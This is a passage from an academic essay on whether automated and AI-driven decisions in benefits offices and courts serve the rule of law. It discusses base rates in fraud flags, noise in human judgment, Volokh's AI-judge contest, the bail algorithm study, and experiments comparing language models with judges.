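Learning algorithms find features that reliably correlate with an outcome, whether or not either causes the other. Bayamlıoğlu gives two examples of features that seem irrelevant: spelling mistakes as a predictor of overweight in a health insurance scheme, and the length of a social media screen name as a factor in credit scoring. Spelling might predict weight if, say, poverty affected both schooling and diet. But an applicant's weight would not change if she improved her spelling, and an insurer who charged her more for spelling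 mistakes would find it hard to explain why she deserved it.

Other correlations are accidents. If a developer tests 1,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 50 will appear related to fraud. Checking the model on fresh cases should remove most of these, but it does not remove correlations like the one between spelling and weight, which are stable but not causal.

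When there are very many variables, developers often combine them into fewer constructed features. These features may no longer correspond to anything in the world, and it can become impossible to say how the result relates to any one fact about the person. *Contesting Automated Decisions* (Bayamlıoğlu, 2018) lists spurious or weak causation, opacity and biased processes among the obstacles that keep people from contesting a system's conclusions about them.

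#### What a flag says about one person

Even if every correlation in a model is genuine, people can easily misjudge what its output means for an individual. Suppose an office has 10,000 claimants, of whom 2 per cent commit fraud. Its model correctly flags 80 per cent of those who do and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 160 | 40 | 200 |
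| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The model flags 650 people, but only 160 of them, about 25 per cent, are guilty. Honest claimants outnumber dishonest ones by 49 to 1, so 5 per cent of the honest group is more people than 80 per cent of the dishonest group.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the same answer. Before the flag, the odds that a claimant has committed fraud are 1 to 49. A flag is 16 times as likely for a fraudster as for an honest claimant (80 per cent against 5), so the odds after it are 16 to 49, or 16 chances in 65. The result depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10 per cent of claimants cheated, 64 per cent of the same model's flags would be right. With fraud at 2 per cent, the model could flag no more than 8 of the 9,800 honest claimants for 95 per cent of its flags to be right.

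The usual way of reporting accuracy hides all this. A vendor could truthfully say that the model classifies 94.7 per cent of claimants correctly, even though a program that never flagged anyone would get 98 per cent right.

The model is still useful. If the office has enough staff to visit 650 homes, it would find 160 cases of fraud by using the model to choose them, compared with about 13 by choosing at random. Ignoring the model would be a poor use of public money. But if the office stopped payments to all 650 households, 490 honest ones would lose their rent money.

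Suppose Ms A is one of the 650. The figure of 25 per cent describes that group. The flag does not show whether she is one of the 160 or one of the 490, so the office still does not know whether she has an undeclared partner. The flag is therefore evidence about the group, but it does not yet give the office a reason specific to her.

Even a flag that was right 95 times in 100 might not be reason enough, as a puzzle from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen suggests. In it, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The chance that any one spectator got in without paying is therefore 50.1 per cent, and a civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not. Yet hardly anyone thinks the organisers should win a case against a spectator on this evidence alone. If they could, they could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid. A common explanation is that the statistic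 would be the same whether or not this spectator had paid, whereas a witness who says she saw him climb the fence would probably not say so if he had come in by the gate. Ms A's score has the same defect if it rests on her age and her past addresses, which would be the same whether or not there was a man in the flat.

The obvious reply is that courts regularly use probabilistic evidence. An expert who reports a DNA match also reports how rare the profile is. Eyewitnesses make mistakes, and nobody has measured how often neighbours are right when they report a man coming and going. It seems odd to trust such testimony but reject evidence whose error rate the office has measured.

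The causative challenge is weak against statistics as such, but strong against features, like the number of house moves, that would look the same if the accusation were false. Its defenders therefore need more than the distinction between personal testimony and impersonal statistics. A DNA trace is at the scene because somebody left it there, and a court weighs it with other evidence that the accused can answer. Some data about claimants are similar. If Ms A's water use doubled in March, a second resident could have caused the increase, and an official can ask her about it. She may reply that the washing machine leaks, and show the repair bill.

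It is also weaker where a decision concerns the future. A lender who wants to know whether an applicant will repay has to generalise from other borrowers in some way, because there can be no witness to something that has not happened yet. Ms A's office does not have that justification for generalising, because somebody can find out who lives in her flat.

### Law as a moral enterprise

In Greenstein's account of the 2018 article, the authority to rule comes from a moral right to rule, which requires rules to be public, general, equal and certain. Greenstein connects this with Fuller's respect for people's capacity to run their own lives, and quotes the legal philosopher Nigel Simmonds, who reads Fuller as refusing to treat a person as a "pliable instrument" for others to manipulate.

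Learned rules strain this relationship because they are hard to live by. Ms A can obey a statute that requires her to declare a partner, but she cannot sensibly plan her life around forty weights that she has never seen and that may be different after the summer. It would be sad if she tried, for instance by staying in a damp flat to keep her number of house moves down.

Günther takes this tendency to its extreme. He describes two ideals he considers false: a perfect law that gives one correct instruction for every situation, and perfect compliance with it. For the first, he draws on Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett, who imagined "micro-directives" in 2017. Their example is a speed limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one driver with twelve years' experience on a rainy Tuesday at 3:27 p.m. The legislature would set only the goal of safe traffic, and software would derive each driver's limit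 from data. Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat defend such personalised law by comparing it with medicine, where nobody insists that all patients take the same dose. The comparison has some force, because a general limit is too strict for some drivers and too lax for others, and the principle "treat like cases alike" does not obviously favour ignoring that difference.

Günther objects that each driver would know only her own directive. She could not compare her treatment with her neighbour's or imagine herself in the neighbour's place, so he expects solidarity between citizens to collapse. Power would also move from the legislature to the executive, which deals with individual circumstances. Above all, he thinks that citizens of a democracy must be able to see themselves as authors of the law as well as its addressees, and to give and demand reasons in both roles. A system that treats them as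 streams of behavioural data does not take what they say into account.

Günther's worry about perfect compliance is different. People hold one another responsible for following norms because they could choose not to. If cars enforce the speed limit themselves, drivers no longer need the judgment and self-control that responsibility presupposes, and Günther fears that they will gradually lose these abilities, along with the ability to recognise an unjust law. *From agency-enhancement intentions to profile-based optimisation tools* (2018) raises the same possibility, describing a "normative muscle" that goes limp when people leave normative decisions to algorithms. Van Grunsven has a related concern that adjudication by AI would disrupt the law's role in helping people notice morally important things they had overlooked.

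The arguments for these predictions about human psychology are philosophical rather than experimental. A speed limiter may not make a driver a worse judge of anything except speed. Günther himself finds it difficult to object to a device that stops a drunk driver from starting the car, and he regards the matter as one of degree, so long as nobody has to choose between technology and responsibility. In a benefits office the danger seems greater for the officials than for Ms A. She still has to decide what to declare, while an official who approves scores all day may get out of practice at asking whether a person has done anything wrong.

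Defenders of learned rules can also say that ordinary government falls short of the moral ideal. Few claimants have read the statute, and offices have always had internal guidelines that parliament never saw. A simple model may even do better on publicity. An office could publish a scorecard of ten items with their weights, apply it equally to everyone, and announce changes in advance. This would meet much of the challenge as Greenstein reports it. But publishing the weights cannot justify them. Ms A would know exactly how many points she lost for each house move, but nobody could tell her why moving house should lower her score.

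### How new is control by code?

Ződi and Bódig think that writers on law and technology, including Brownsword, Hildebrandt and William Lucy, who has written of the "death of law", exaggerate the novelty of control by code. They think these writers contrast code with a traditional picture of law drawn from fields such as crime, contract and tort, where people mostly choose how to comply and courts settle disputes afterwards. But modern states have also long relied on rules that prescribe in advance and in detail what somebody must do. A duty to fit a fire alarm of a certain specification, for example, leaves far fewer options than a duty not to injure people by carelessness. Many detailed rules can be turned into checklists, which can easily be turned into software. Governments do this partly because voters keep demanding regulation but don't want to pay for enough officials to enforce it.

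Ződi and Bódig also reject Brownsword's account of the golf cart. They argue that although the players no longer have a rule to follow, the people who control the carts' settings do, and they can break it. They conclude that regulation always guides some people by norms and constrains others by different means, and that technology shifts the boundary between the two groups. They similarly resist Hildebrandt's idea of a "technological normativity" that can exist without anyone deliberately issuing a norm, because they think it leaves out the designers.

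This usefully corrects the idea that software has suddenly replaced government by rules. It is less relevant to Ms A's fraud score, because Ződi and Bódig expressly set predictive decision systems aside and deal with measures that make violations impossible or very difficult. Günther's history suggests that learned rules have old roots too. In the 1790s Condorcet was already recommending the calculus of probability as a way to improve laws, although a legislator who consulted population statistics still had to write the rule.

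Ződi and Bódig offer a test that applies to both kinds of system. They hold that the basic concepts of legal theory survive as long as somebody bears responsibility for how the technology affects other people. Lucy had suggested that data-driven systems might leave nobody responsible, and Ződi and Bódig answer that this possibility is hypothetical. They would probably be right about the fraud score, since identifiable people chose its features, labels and threshold. But the difficulty that Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes point to remains even when somebody is legally responsible for a decision, because that person may still be unable to give a reason for the part of the rule that produced it.

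### Common ground with Hildebrandt, and a difference

Leenes and Hildebrandt jointly supervised Bayamlıoğlu's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for contesting automated decisions* (2023). All three deny that a successful prediction can legally justify a decision, and they want the affected person to be able to dispute the standard behind the decision as well as the data.

Hildebrandt's argument differs from that of Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes on rules that people write in code. For Hildebrandt, the problem already arises when a programmer replaces "partner" with "two registered adults", because this settles the interpretation before Ms A has said anything. The 2018 article contrasts learned rules with consciously designed ones, so its argument does not cover the two-adult rule, which is consciously designed. An office that accepted only the 2018 argument could scrap its fraud model, return to hand-written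 conditions and consider the problem solved, but Hildebrandt would still object to those conditions.

Bayamlıoğlu is also more comfortable than Hildebrandt with the language of rules. He proposes to reconstruct an automated decision in "if-then" form, as the application of norms to facts, so that a person can see what to challenge. Hildebrandt is wary of that form when a program uses it to apply the law. Their proposals are compatible, since Bayamlıoğlu wants the reconstruction to support argument, not replace it. But he admits that the rules and inputs of a learned system are hard to uncover.

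The 2018 argument adds a complaint that does not depend on open-textured language. As McBride noted, a learned model contains no legal rule whose wording Ms A could dispute. She can object instead that nobody with authority decided that moving house should count against her, and that her moves do not show who lives in her flat.

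## The case that automation can strengthen the rule of law

Hildebrandt, Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes compare software with a legal system in which officials interpret the statute and courts correct their mistakes. Writers who expect automation to strengthen the rule of law compare it with the officials Ms A is likely to meet. Those officials may be tired or prejudiced, or so far behind that her rent falls due before anyone opens her file. If a different official would have let her keep her benefit, the outcome depended partly on who handled her case and not only on the statute.

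These writers rely on congruence, the last of Fuller's eight principles, which requires officials to follow the announced rules. Tasioulas explains in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that people cannot guide their conduct by those rules if officials follow different ones. Fuller listed prejudice, bribery, indifference and stupidity among the things that can destroy congruence. Software does not take bribes or get tired, so it might apply the announced law more faithfully than people do. Tasioulas doubts that it would, but he accepts that fallible human judgment often satisfies the principle poorly.

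Software might also apply the law sooner. Tasioulas mentions backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, citing Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology. Ms A's right to her arrears would help her little if a court enforced it only after she had lost the flat.

### Noise

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, defines noise as unwanted variability in judgment, as distinct from bias, which pushes decisions in one direction. With the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Olivier Sibony, he distinguishes three kinds of noise. Level noise arises because some officials are generally stricter than others. Pattern noise arises when one official is hard on claimants with depression and generous to those with chronic pain, while a colleague does the reverse. Occasion noise is variation in one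 person's judgments, which may be harsher after a bad night or a football team's defeat.

The best-known figures come from American asylum cases. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared immigration judges who sat in the same court and heard applicants of the same nationality. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. The applicants had different stories and some had better lawyers, but such differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 83 percentage points. The figures measure disagreement and do not show which judge was closer to the law.

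The evidence that tiredness affects judges is weaker. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a 2011 finding that the share of favourable parole rulings fell steadily during a session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. Critics replied that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break. Hunger may therefore explain much less of the pattern than news headlines suggested.

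Sunstein argues that algorithms eliminate noise because they give the same answer every time. In *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), he adds that they do not use the mental shortcuts that mislead people, though they can perpetuate discrimination if their data reflect it. His claim about consistency holds for a fixed program that receives the same input, but an office that retrains its fraud model every summer may score the same household differently in June and September.

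Removing noise does not always reduce error. For decisions about amounts, statisticians can split the average squared error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the law entitles each of three claimants to 600 euros a month, and officials award them 500, 600 and 700. The awards are right on average, so the bias is zero, and the mean squared error of about 6,700 comes entirely from noise. A program that awarded everybody 560 euros would have no noise and a mean squared error of only 1,600. A program that awarded everybody 500 euros would be just as consistent, but its mean squared error would be 10,000, which is higher than the officials'.

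Sunstein does not recommend consistency in all circumstances. He would compare the costs of errors with the costs of deciding, and he considers software that advises an official less controversial than software that decides. The American Social Security Administration handles up to 2.5 million disability claims a year, and Engstrom and Ho, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, describe the AI tools it uses in deciding them. Sunstein also thinks people must choose which errors they mind more. He might accept an algorithm that paid a million deserving claimants and three undeserving ones, but not one that paid ten deserving claimants and a million undeserving ones.

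### Judging the output and not the method

A particular program still has to be tested against the people it would replace. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh (2019) proposes doing this through a competition, which he names after John Henry, the railway worker in a folk song who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average performers carry out the same ten tasks, and a panel of experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer, since an employer who cannot hire a whole team of exceptional people does not need a program that outperforms them. The standard depends on the post, so a program intended for the Supreme Court would have to compete with experienced appellate judges.

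Lawyers often disagree about the correct answer to legal questions, so Volokh would ask the panel whether an opinion persuades them. In his view, a program that can write persuasive briefs is already close to being able to act as a judge. It would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible result, then choose the result whose opinion has the highest estimated power to persuade. In Ms A's case, it would draft one opinion holding that her weekend visitor lives with her and another holding that he does not, and issue the more persuasive one.

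Volokh would judge the program by its opinions, whether or not it "really" follows rules. He imagines a program called Hal, which contains the rules of law and instructions for applying them, and another called Robby, which generates millions of opinions and screens them against the precedents. If Robby's opinions persuade the panel more often, he would appoint Robby. Susskind calls this approach "outcome-thinking". He uses the term "AI fallacy" for the assumption that machines can do people's work only by copying how people do it.

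Volokh would first have the program draft opinions for human judges, as their staff lawyers do, and would let it decide cases only if the judges almost never needed to correct it. He compares this with a law firm that stops checking every brief an associate writes once it has made her a partner. Companies could also try such a program in private arbitration before any state imposed it on a criminal defendant. The American Arbitration Association has since developed an AI arbitration platform, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*. Volokh thinks the country would have to amend its constitutions to allow AI judges in American courts.

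Persuasion is a poor test of facts, because a false account can be convincing. For fact-finding, Volokh therefore suggests a different contest, in which the program and several human judges would watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later. This matters for Ms A, whose case may depend less on the meaning of "partner" than on whether the office believes what she says about the man's flat.

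Even on questions of law, a skilful opinion may persuade readers of something unsound. Volokh answers that retired judges have spent decades resisting manipulation. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) offers him some support. In the experiment, language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their factual answers were correct 72 per cent of the time on average, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40 per cent of the time. The examiners noticed the flaws despite the fluent prose, though one observed that it looked legitimate until you read it carefully, and the committee feared that it would fool inexperienced lawyers. When another model graded the answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. Models have improved so much that the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is still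 a reason to choose a careful human panel.

A harder problem is that the panel can grade only the cases it receives. A program might do well on 200 ordinary households and then mishandle the separated couple who cannot afford to live apart, because the organisers did not think of them either. Human judges also face cases that nobody tested them on. Volokh could reply that the program's written opinion at least lets readers see what went wrong. He expects AI judges to give more written reasons than human judges, who often rule in a single line.

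*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) objects that producing text, however good, is not enough to make a legitimate act of legal interpretation, and that advocates of language models have not explained what else is needed. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) argues that textualists, who hold that judges should apply the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, ultimately value predictability. Kieffaber also argues that an AI judge in a newly founded country would be more predictable than any existing court, so a textualist who is horrified by the idea must admit to caring about something else. That conclusion follows only if predictability is the sole value behind textualism, and many textualists also care about who has the authority to decide.

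### Automation within existing law

The administrative lawyer Cary Coglianese thinks that American administrative law can accommodate extensive automation without fundamental change. An inspector who fines a food company for storing meat too warm must show that the thermometer is accurate, but need not explain how it works. Coglianese would apply the same reasoning to a learned model. The agency would disclose the model's objective and the general type of algorithm, and show by testing that the model meets that objective at least as well as the existing procedure.

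Coglianese sees automation as a culmination of administrative law, which developed largely to keep officials within the powers the legislature had delegated to them. A program has no career to advance and no friends in the regulated industry to favor. It also needs an objective that can be stated mathematically, which may push legislators to say more exactly what they want. He cautions, however, that people would still need opportunities to speak to a human being who acknowledges their situation.

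The thermometer is a good comparison for a device that measures a fact, but less so for a program that applies an interpretation of a statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that judges must decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency. An American court might accept an agency's tests of a water meter, but it would still have to decide whether the legislature meant "partner" to cover a second registered adult.

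Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, describe established human procedures as algorithms too, and want agencies to decide case by case whether a human or a digital algorithm would work better for a given task. The constitutional scholar Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks whether people should have a right to refuse decisions made by machines. People choose a model's design and training data, so every machine decision already has some human element. Huq concludes that the right would have to be a right to a human judgment after the model has classified the person.

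Huq then looks for a justification for the right and finds none that works in general. Machines are usually more accurate than people at tasks both can do, and American law guarantees only that a procedure keeps errors to an acceptable level overall. A machine may be opaque, but a judge's mind is opaque too. People understandably want to take part in decisions, but criminal defendants mostly do so through lawyers. Huq disputes that a human decision always respects people's dignity more. A claimant may find it humiliating when a hurried official, who may simply dislike her, airs her failings. He also rejects a general right based on the machine's lack of individual attention and reasons, or on its wider effects on society.

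Huq offers "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human decision, which would include protection for due process, privacy and equality. He argues that nobody should use a machine when the decision requires a moral judgment or when there is no suitable quantity to predict, as when an employer has no good measure of job performance.

Huq also doubts that individual appeals are a good way to correct errors. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines that the parents who contest low grades are mainly wealthy, and that their children deserved those grades. If human reviewers wrongly raise some of the grades, the appeals increase the number of errors. He therefore wants reviewers to examine how the whole system performs as well as single cases.

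This is a good argument for inspecting the whole system, but it is less helpful to a claimant who has evidence. Of every 100 people with a well-calibrated score of 0.82, 18 are honest. If Ms A is one of them, better calibration will not get her rent money back. She needs somebody to look at the man's lease. The due process that Huq includes in his right could give her that chance, which calibration cannot.

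### The bail study

For years, bail was the standard example of a decision that an algorithm makes better than judges. American judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. In some places, the law allows them to consider only how likely a defendant is to flee, while elsewhere they also consider whether the defendant will commit a crime. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm that predicted these risks from information judges had at the bail hearing, such as the current charge and prior criminal record. Sunstein reports their results in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the Blog of the APA.

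If the algorithm had chosen whom to jail, crime could have fallen by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people jailed could have fallen by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Judges released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 per cent. Of those released, 56.3 per cent failed to return to court and 62.7 per cent were arrested again.

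Sunstein attributes part of the difference to "current offense bias". Judges treated dangerous defendants as safe if the latest charge was minor, and safe defendants as dangerous if it was serious. In related work, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan found that defendants' police photographs helped predict whom judges would jail. Even after the researchers controlled for race, skin colour and demographics, judges were more likely to release people who looked well groomed, which a judge could hardly give as a reason in court.

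The study measured predictive accuracy, but nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers had to estimate this, partly by comparing strict and lenient judges, so their figures for crime and jail rates are simulations of a policy that no court had adopted. The algorithm's advantage also depends on whether the judges were trying to predict the same thing. A judge may have predicted a defendant's behaviour quite well but released her despite the risk because she was the sole carer of a small child.

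Huq cites a similar estimate for domestic violence cases. About 20 per cent of released defendants offended again, and Richard Berk and colleagues calculated that machine-led decisions about release could reduce this to 10 per cent. Both studies concern outcomes that can be observed, such as whether a released defendant comes back to court.

However, neither result makes individual behaviour predictable. Sunstein stresses that successful algorithms do better across large populations and are usually not spectacularly better. Even in the group that looked most dangerous, nearly 44 per cent of the defendants judges released came back to court.

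### Language models in the judge's chair

Language models made it possible to test something closer to judging, because they can read the same briefs as a judge. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment used four versions of the case, varying how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed and whether the lower court's ruling agreed with precedent. If either factor influences a decision-maker, the rate of upheld rulings should change with it.

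The portrait influenced the judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o, like law students who had taken part in the same experiment, was influenced more by precedent. Posner and Saran changed the model's instructions to make it behave more like a judge, with little success. They conclude that it followed the law more accurately than the judges, but ask whether that made it a better judge or a worse one, since most people would not want law students as judges.

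The experiment measured agreement with a legal rule in one invented appeal. Its 31 judges were divided among four versions of the case, about eight to each, so the experiment cannot show how federal judges decide in general. It also cannot show why sympathy influenced these judges. They may have been partial to a sympathetic defendant, or thought that justice required them to weigh his conduct.

In a lecture at Chicago in April 2026, Posner reported a further experiment, in which judges and models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute under either a firm rule or a looser standard. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models made no mistakes. Judges seemed to follow the law more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. This experiment is better evidence for the defenders of automation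 than the war crimes appeal, because some of the judges' departures from the law were plain errors that could not be defended as equity. Still, Posner does not expect models to replace judges soon, partly because the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision.

Other experiments compare how much people's and models' answers vary. For *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), people and models answered 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard used in much of the law. The models' answers were generally close to people's, but people's varied far more. The two distributions differed significantly on 23 questions, and the difference was very large on four. *Generative Gap Filling* also finds much more disagreement among people than among models, even with different model families, settings and prompts. It adds that lawyers can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when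 to distrust its answer.

However, agreement between models depends on the question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes 158,388 decisions by five AI systems about whether somebody should break a contract for a more profitable opportunity if the other party would be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 per cent of the time. An agency using either model would get consistent advice, but that advice would depend on which one its purchasing department had chosen. This is level noise again, between offices instead of officials, and a single purchasing contract could spread it across a country.

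A model can also rule consistently while being swayed by the quality of the lawyers. If Ms A cannot afford a lawyer and the office has an excellent one, a model that responds to skilful argument may rule for the office every time. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test for this, in which models of differing ability act as advocates and 20 model configurations decide the cases. All the deciders receive identical prompts, so differences in their rulings come from the deciders themselves. The test would be a useful addition to Volokh's contest, which counts the ability to persuade in a program's favour.

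In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every argued case in the US Supreme Court's 2025 term. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but the usual measures overstated how well the models had done. The Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so a model that always predicted reversal would score well. Even a perfect forecast would not show whether the justices' decisions were right.

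The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors are considerably more capable, so any particular error rate is probably higher than a current system's. Greater ability will not by itself settle how much weight a judge should give to sympathy, or whether a promise is worth keeping when breaking it would be advantageous.

### Consistency without authority

The program that counts registered adults would do extremely well on a test of consistency, because it will give the same answer for Ms A's household every time it is run. But the office has no authority for the condition that the program applies, and measuring noise cannot reveal that.

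To measure accuracy, researchers need answers they have reason to accept as correct. The bail study took these from later events, and the choice-of-law experiment took them from a body of law that the researchers thought clear. In benefit cases, old decisions are the easiest source, but a high score against them shows only that the model agrees with the officials, and the office bought the model because those officials were unreliable. An expert panel would be better, though the office would then be measuring agreement with the panel.

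Defenders reply that human decisions face the same problem. Nobody has a list of correct answers to check a judge against, and governments appoint judges on their reputation and credentials without a blind test. Volokh asks how anyone who consistently finds a judge's opinions correct could still call the judge bad at judging. A program is in some ways easier to check than a person. Before using it on real cases, an office can run it on 10,000 invented households, then change only the claimant's sex or surname and see whether the result changes. The office could give officials a few invented files too, but they would soon get tired and might guess what the test was for.

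Defenders of automation argue that critics cannot fairly demand proof of correctness from software while requiring only a law degree of officials. Solove and Matsumi (2023) respond in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that this comparison leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. The defenders' argument also shows only that the lack of an agreed answer is no reason to prefer officials. It gives no reason to prefer software, because it does not supply the answer.

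Officials differ on many questions even where the law is clear, such as how to count a claimant's savings or from which day to pay. That variation is error, and a tested program that removed it would bring the law as applied closer to the law as announced. But if ten experienced officials split six to four on whether the separated couple in the two-bedroom flat are still partners, the split may mean that the statute does not settle the question. A program that always applied the majority view would make the office consistent, but it might also hide a disagreement that a court ought to resolve.

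## The case for keeping some decisions with people

Some writers would want a person to decide certain cases even if a program had won Volokh's contest and decided cases as well as the officials and judges it would replace. They argue partly that machines do some things badly, such as noticing an unusual circumstance, but this objection would lose its force if machines improved. They also appeal to what decision-makers owe the people they judge, which better machines might not change.

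The arguments also differ in the decisions they cover. Useful test cases are a parking fine, a child benefit that an office pays automatically from the birth register, an assessment of how far a disability limits someone's life, and a prison sentence.

Tasioulas deliberately chooses a hard case for his argument. He adopts the narrow conception of the rule of law, which is the easiest for a machine to satisfy, and considers only whether AI should replace appellate judges, who apply the law to a given set of facts. He leaves aside equity and mercy, although he has defended both elsewhere. He raises some practical doubts, such as that litigants may learn to game the system, or that lawyers who no longer decide cases may lose the skill to check the machine. But his main argument is that it matters how a decision is made. For example, someone choosing a life partner has a reason to choose well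 and also a reason to make the choice herself, even if her parents or a government data analyst would choose better.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

The computer scientist Reuben Binns has defended human discretion on the grounds of individual justice, the idea that somebody should assess each case on its own merits and not by generalising from earlier cases. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes similarly contrasts predictive algorithms, whose authority rests on what is true of whole populations, with courts, which have traditionally claimed authority because they examine the individual carefully.

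A disability assessment might include a question about whether the claimant can walk 50 metres. A hypothetical claimant, Mr B, can do so on most days, but about one day in five he cannot get out of bed, and no employer will keep him. The form has no box for this, but a doctor who talked to him for ten minutes would probably find out.

But the doctor generalises too. She understands Mr B's bad days because she has seen other patients with his condition, though far fewer than a model's training data might contain. Individual justice therefore makes more sense as a willingness to consider any relevant fact the person raises, even one nobody anticipated, than as judging without generalisations. A model with forty fixed inputs cannot do this. On this reading, though, the argument does not rule out a language model, which can read Mr B's letter about his bad days, perhaps more patiently than a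 busy doctor.

The case for keeping a decision with a person hardly applies to child benefit if the law pays the same amount for every registered child, because nothing else about the family is relevant. It occasionally applies to a parking fine, for instance when a driver stopped because her passenger was having a heart attack, but she can usually explain that afterwards without much harm. The case is stronger for disability assessments and prison sentences, because they depend on facts that no list can fully cover, and a mistake can do serious damage before anyone corrects it.

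### When the rule gives the wrong result

People want a judge to notice unusual facts and, when necessary, to act on them against the wording of the rule. Aristotle called this equity. He argued that because laws are general, they sometimes produce an injustice that the legislator did not foresee, and the judge should then decide as the legislator would have done. Kant, whom Tasioulas quotes, disapproved, calling equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard".

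Sunstein and his co-authors treat the freedom to depart from rules as a source of noise, or unwanted variation. Tasioulas replies that this depends on whether there are good reasons to depart from the rule and whether officials reliably recognise them. If every official cancels the fine of a driver with a sick passenger, they all depart from the rule without creating noise.

Language models have so far been poor at balancing a legal rule against the justice of a particular case. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases. The people weighed both law and justice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice.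 Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents had little effect. They became somewhat less rigid when prompted to consider sympathy for a litigant or to predict what judges would decide, but they remained far more rigid than people.

GPT-4o had been similarly rigid in the war crimes experiment. Posner and Saran concluded from it, in a passage the American bankruptcy judge Norton quotes, that the apparent weakness of human judges is a strength, because judges can depart from rules that would produce bad outcomes.

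These results do not rule out a later model striking the balance. The tested models could already decide by either standard when told to. A harder question is who would choose the balance. A judge who departs from a rule has to justify doing so in that case, and the next judge may disagree. A ministry that adjusted how readily a model departs from rules would set the balance for every case at once, and would probably not tell anyone.

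Legality also limits the argument. Ms A's caseworker may think the partner rule is harsh, but she has no power to keep paying unless the statute provides for hardship. Equity matters most where the law gives the decision-maker some discretion. It usually does in sentencing and sometimes in disability schemes, and many councils can cancel a parking fine for a good reason. A child benefit with fixed conditions leaves the office little discretion, whether a person or a computer makes the payment.

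### Conforming to a rule and following it

A decision conforms to a rule if it has the result that the rule requires. The decision-maker follows the rule only if she reaches that result because the rule requires it. An official who drew lots to decide which benefits to stop would sometimes stop one that the law required her to stop, but even then she would not be following the law.

Volokh thinks reliable conformity is enough if the opinions are persuasive. Tasioulas disagrees, and illustrates the difference with two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor has learned by trial and error which treatments work, prescribes one without explanation and hurries to the next patient. The free doctor studies the illness, explains it to the patient and gets his consent before treating him. Only the free doctor treats the patient as someone who can understand reasons, even though both may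 prescribe the same medicine.

Tasioulas holds that the rule of law mainly serves rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's habits and wishes, weigh the reasons for an action and act on the result. A published statute gives Ms A reasons she can use to plan her life. If the official judges her by the same reasons, she can check whether he applied them properly and dispute his decision if he did not. She also knows that her arguments could have changed the decision, and that if it was lawful, this was not merely a coincidence.

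A coincidence may also end without warning. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was relying on whether there was snow in the picture, so it would misclassify a husky in the snow. Similarly, Lex Machina, a system that reportedly forecasts American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, uses facts such as the names of the judges and law firms and the value of the claim. However accurate the forecasts, a litigant could not accept "your lawyers usually lose before this judge" as a reason she *should* lose.

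A system could make a decision first and add a proper legal justification afterwards. Tasioulas calls this "a fool's gold version" if the justification played no part in producing the decision, as is particularly clear when a second system writes it.

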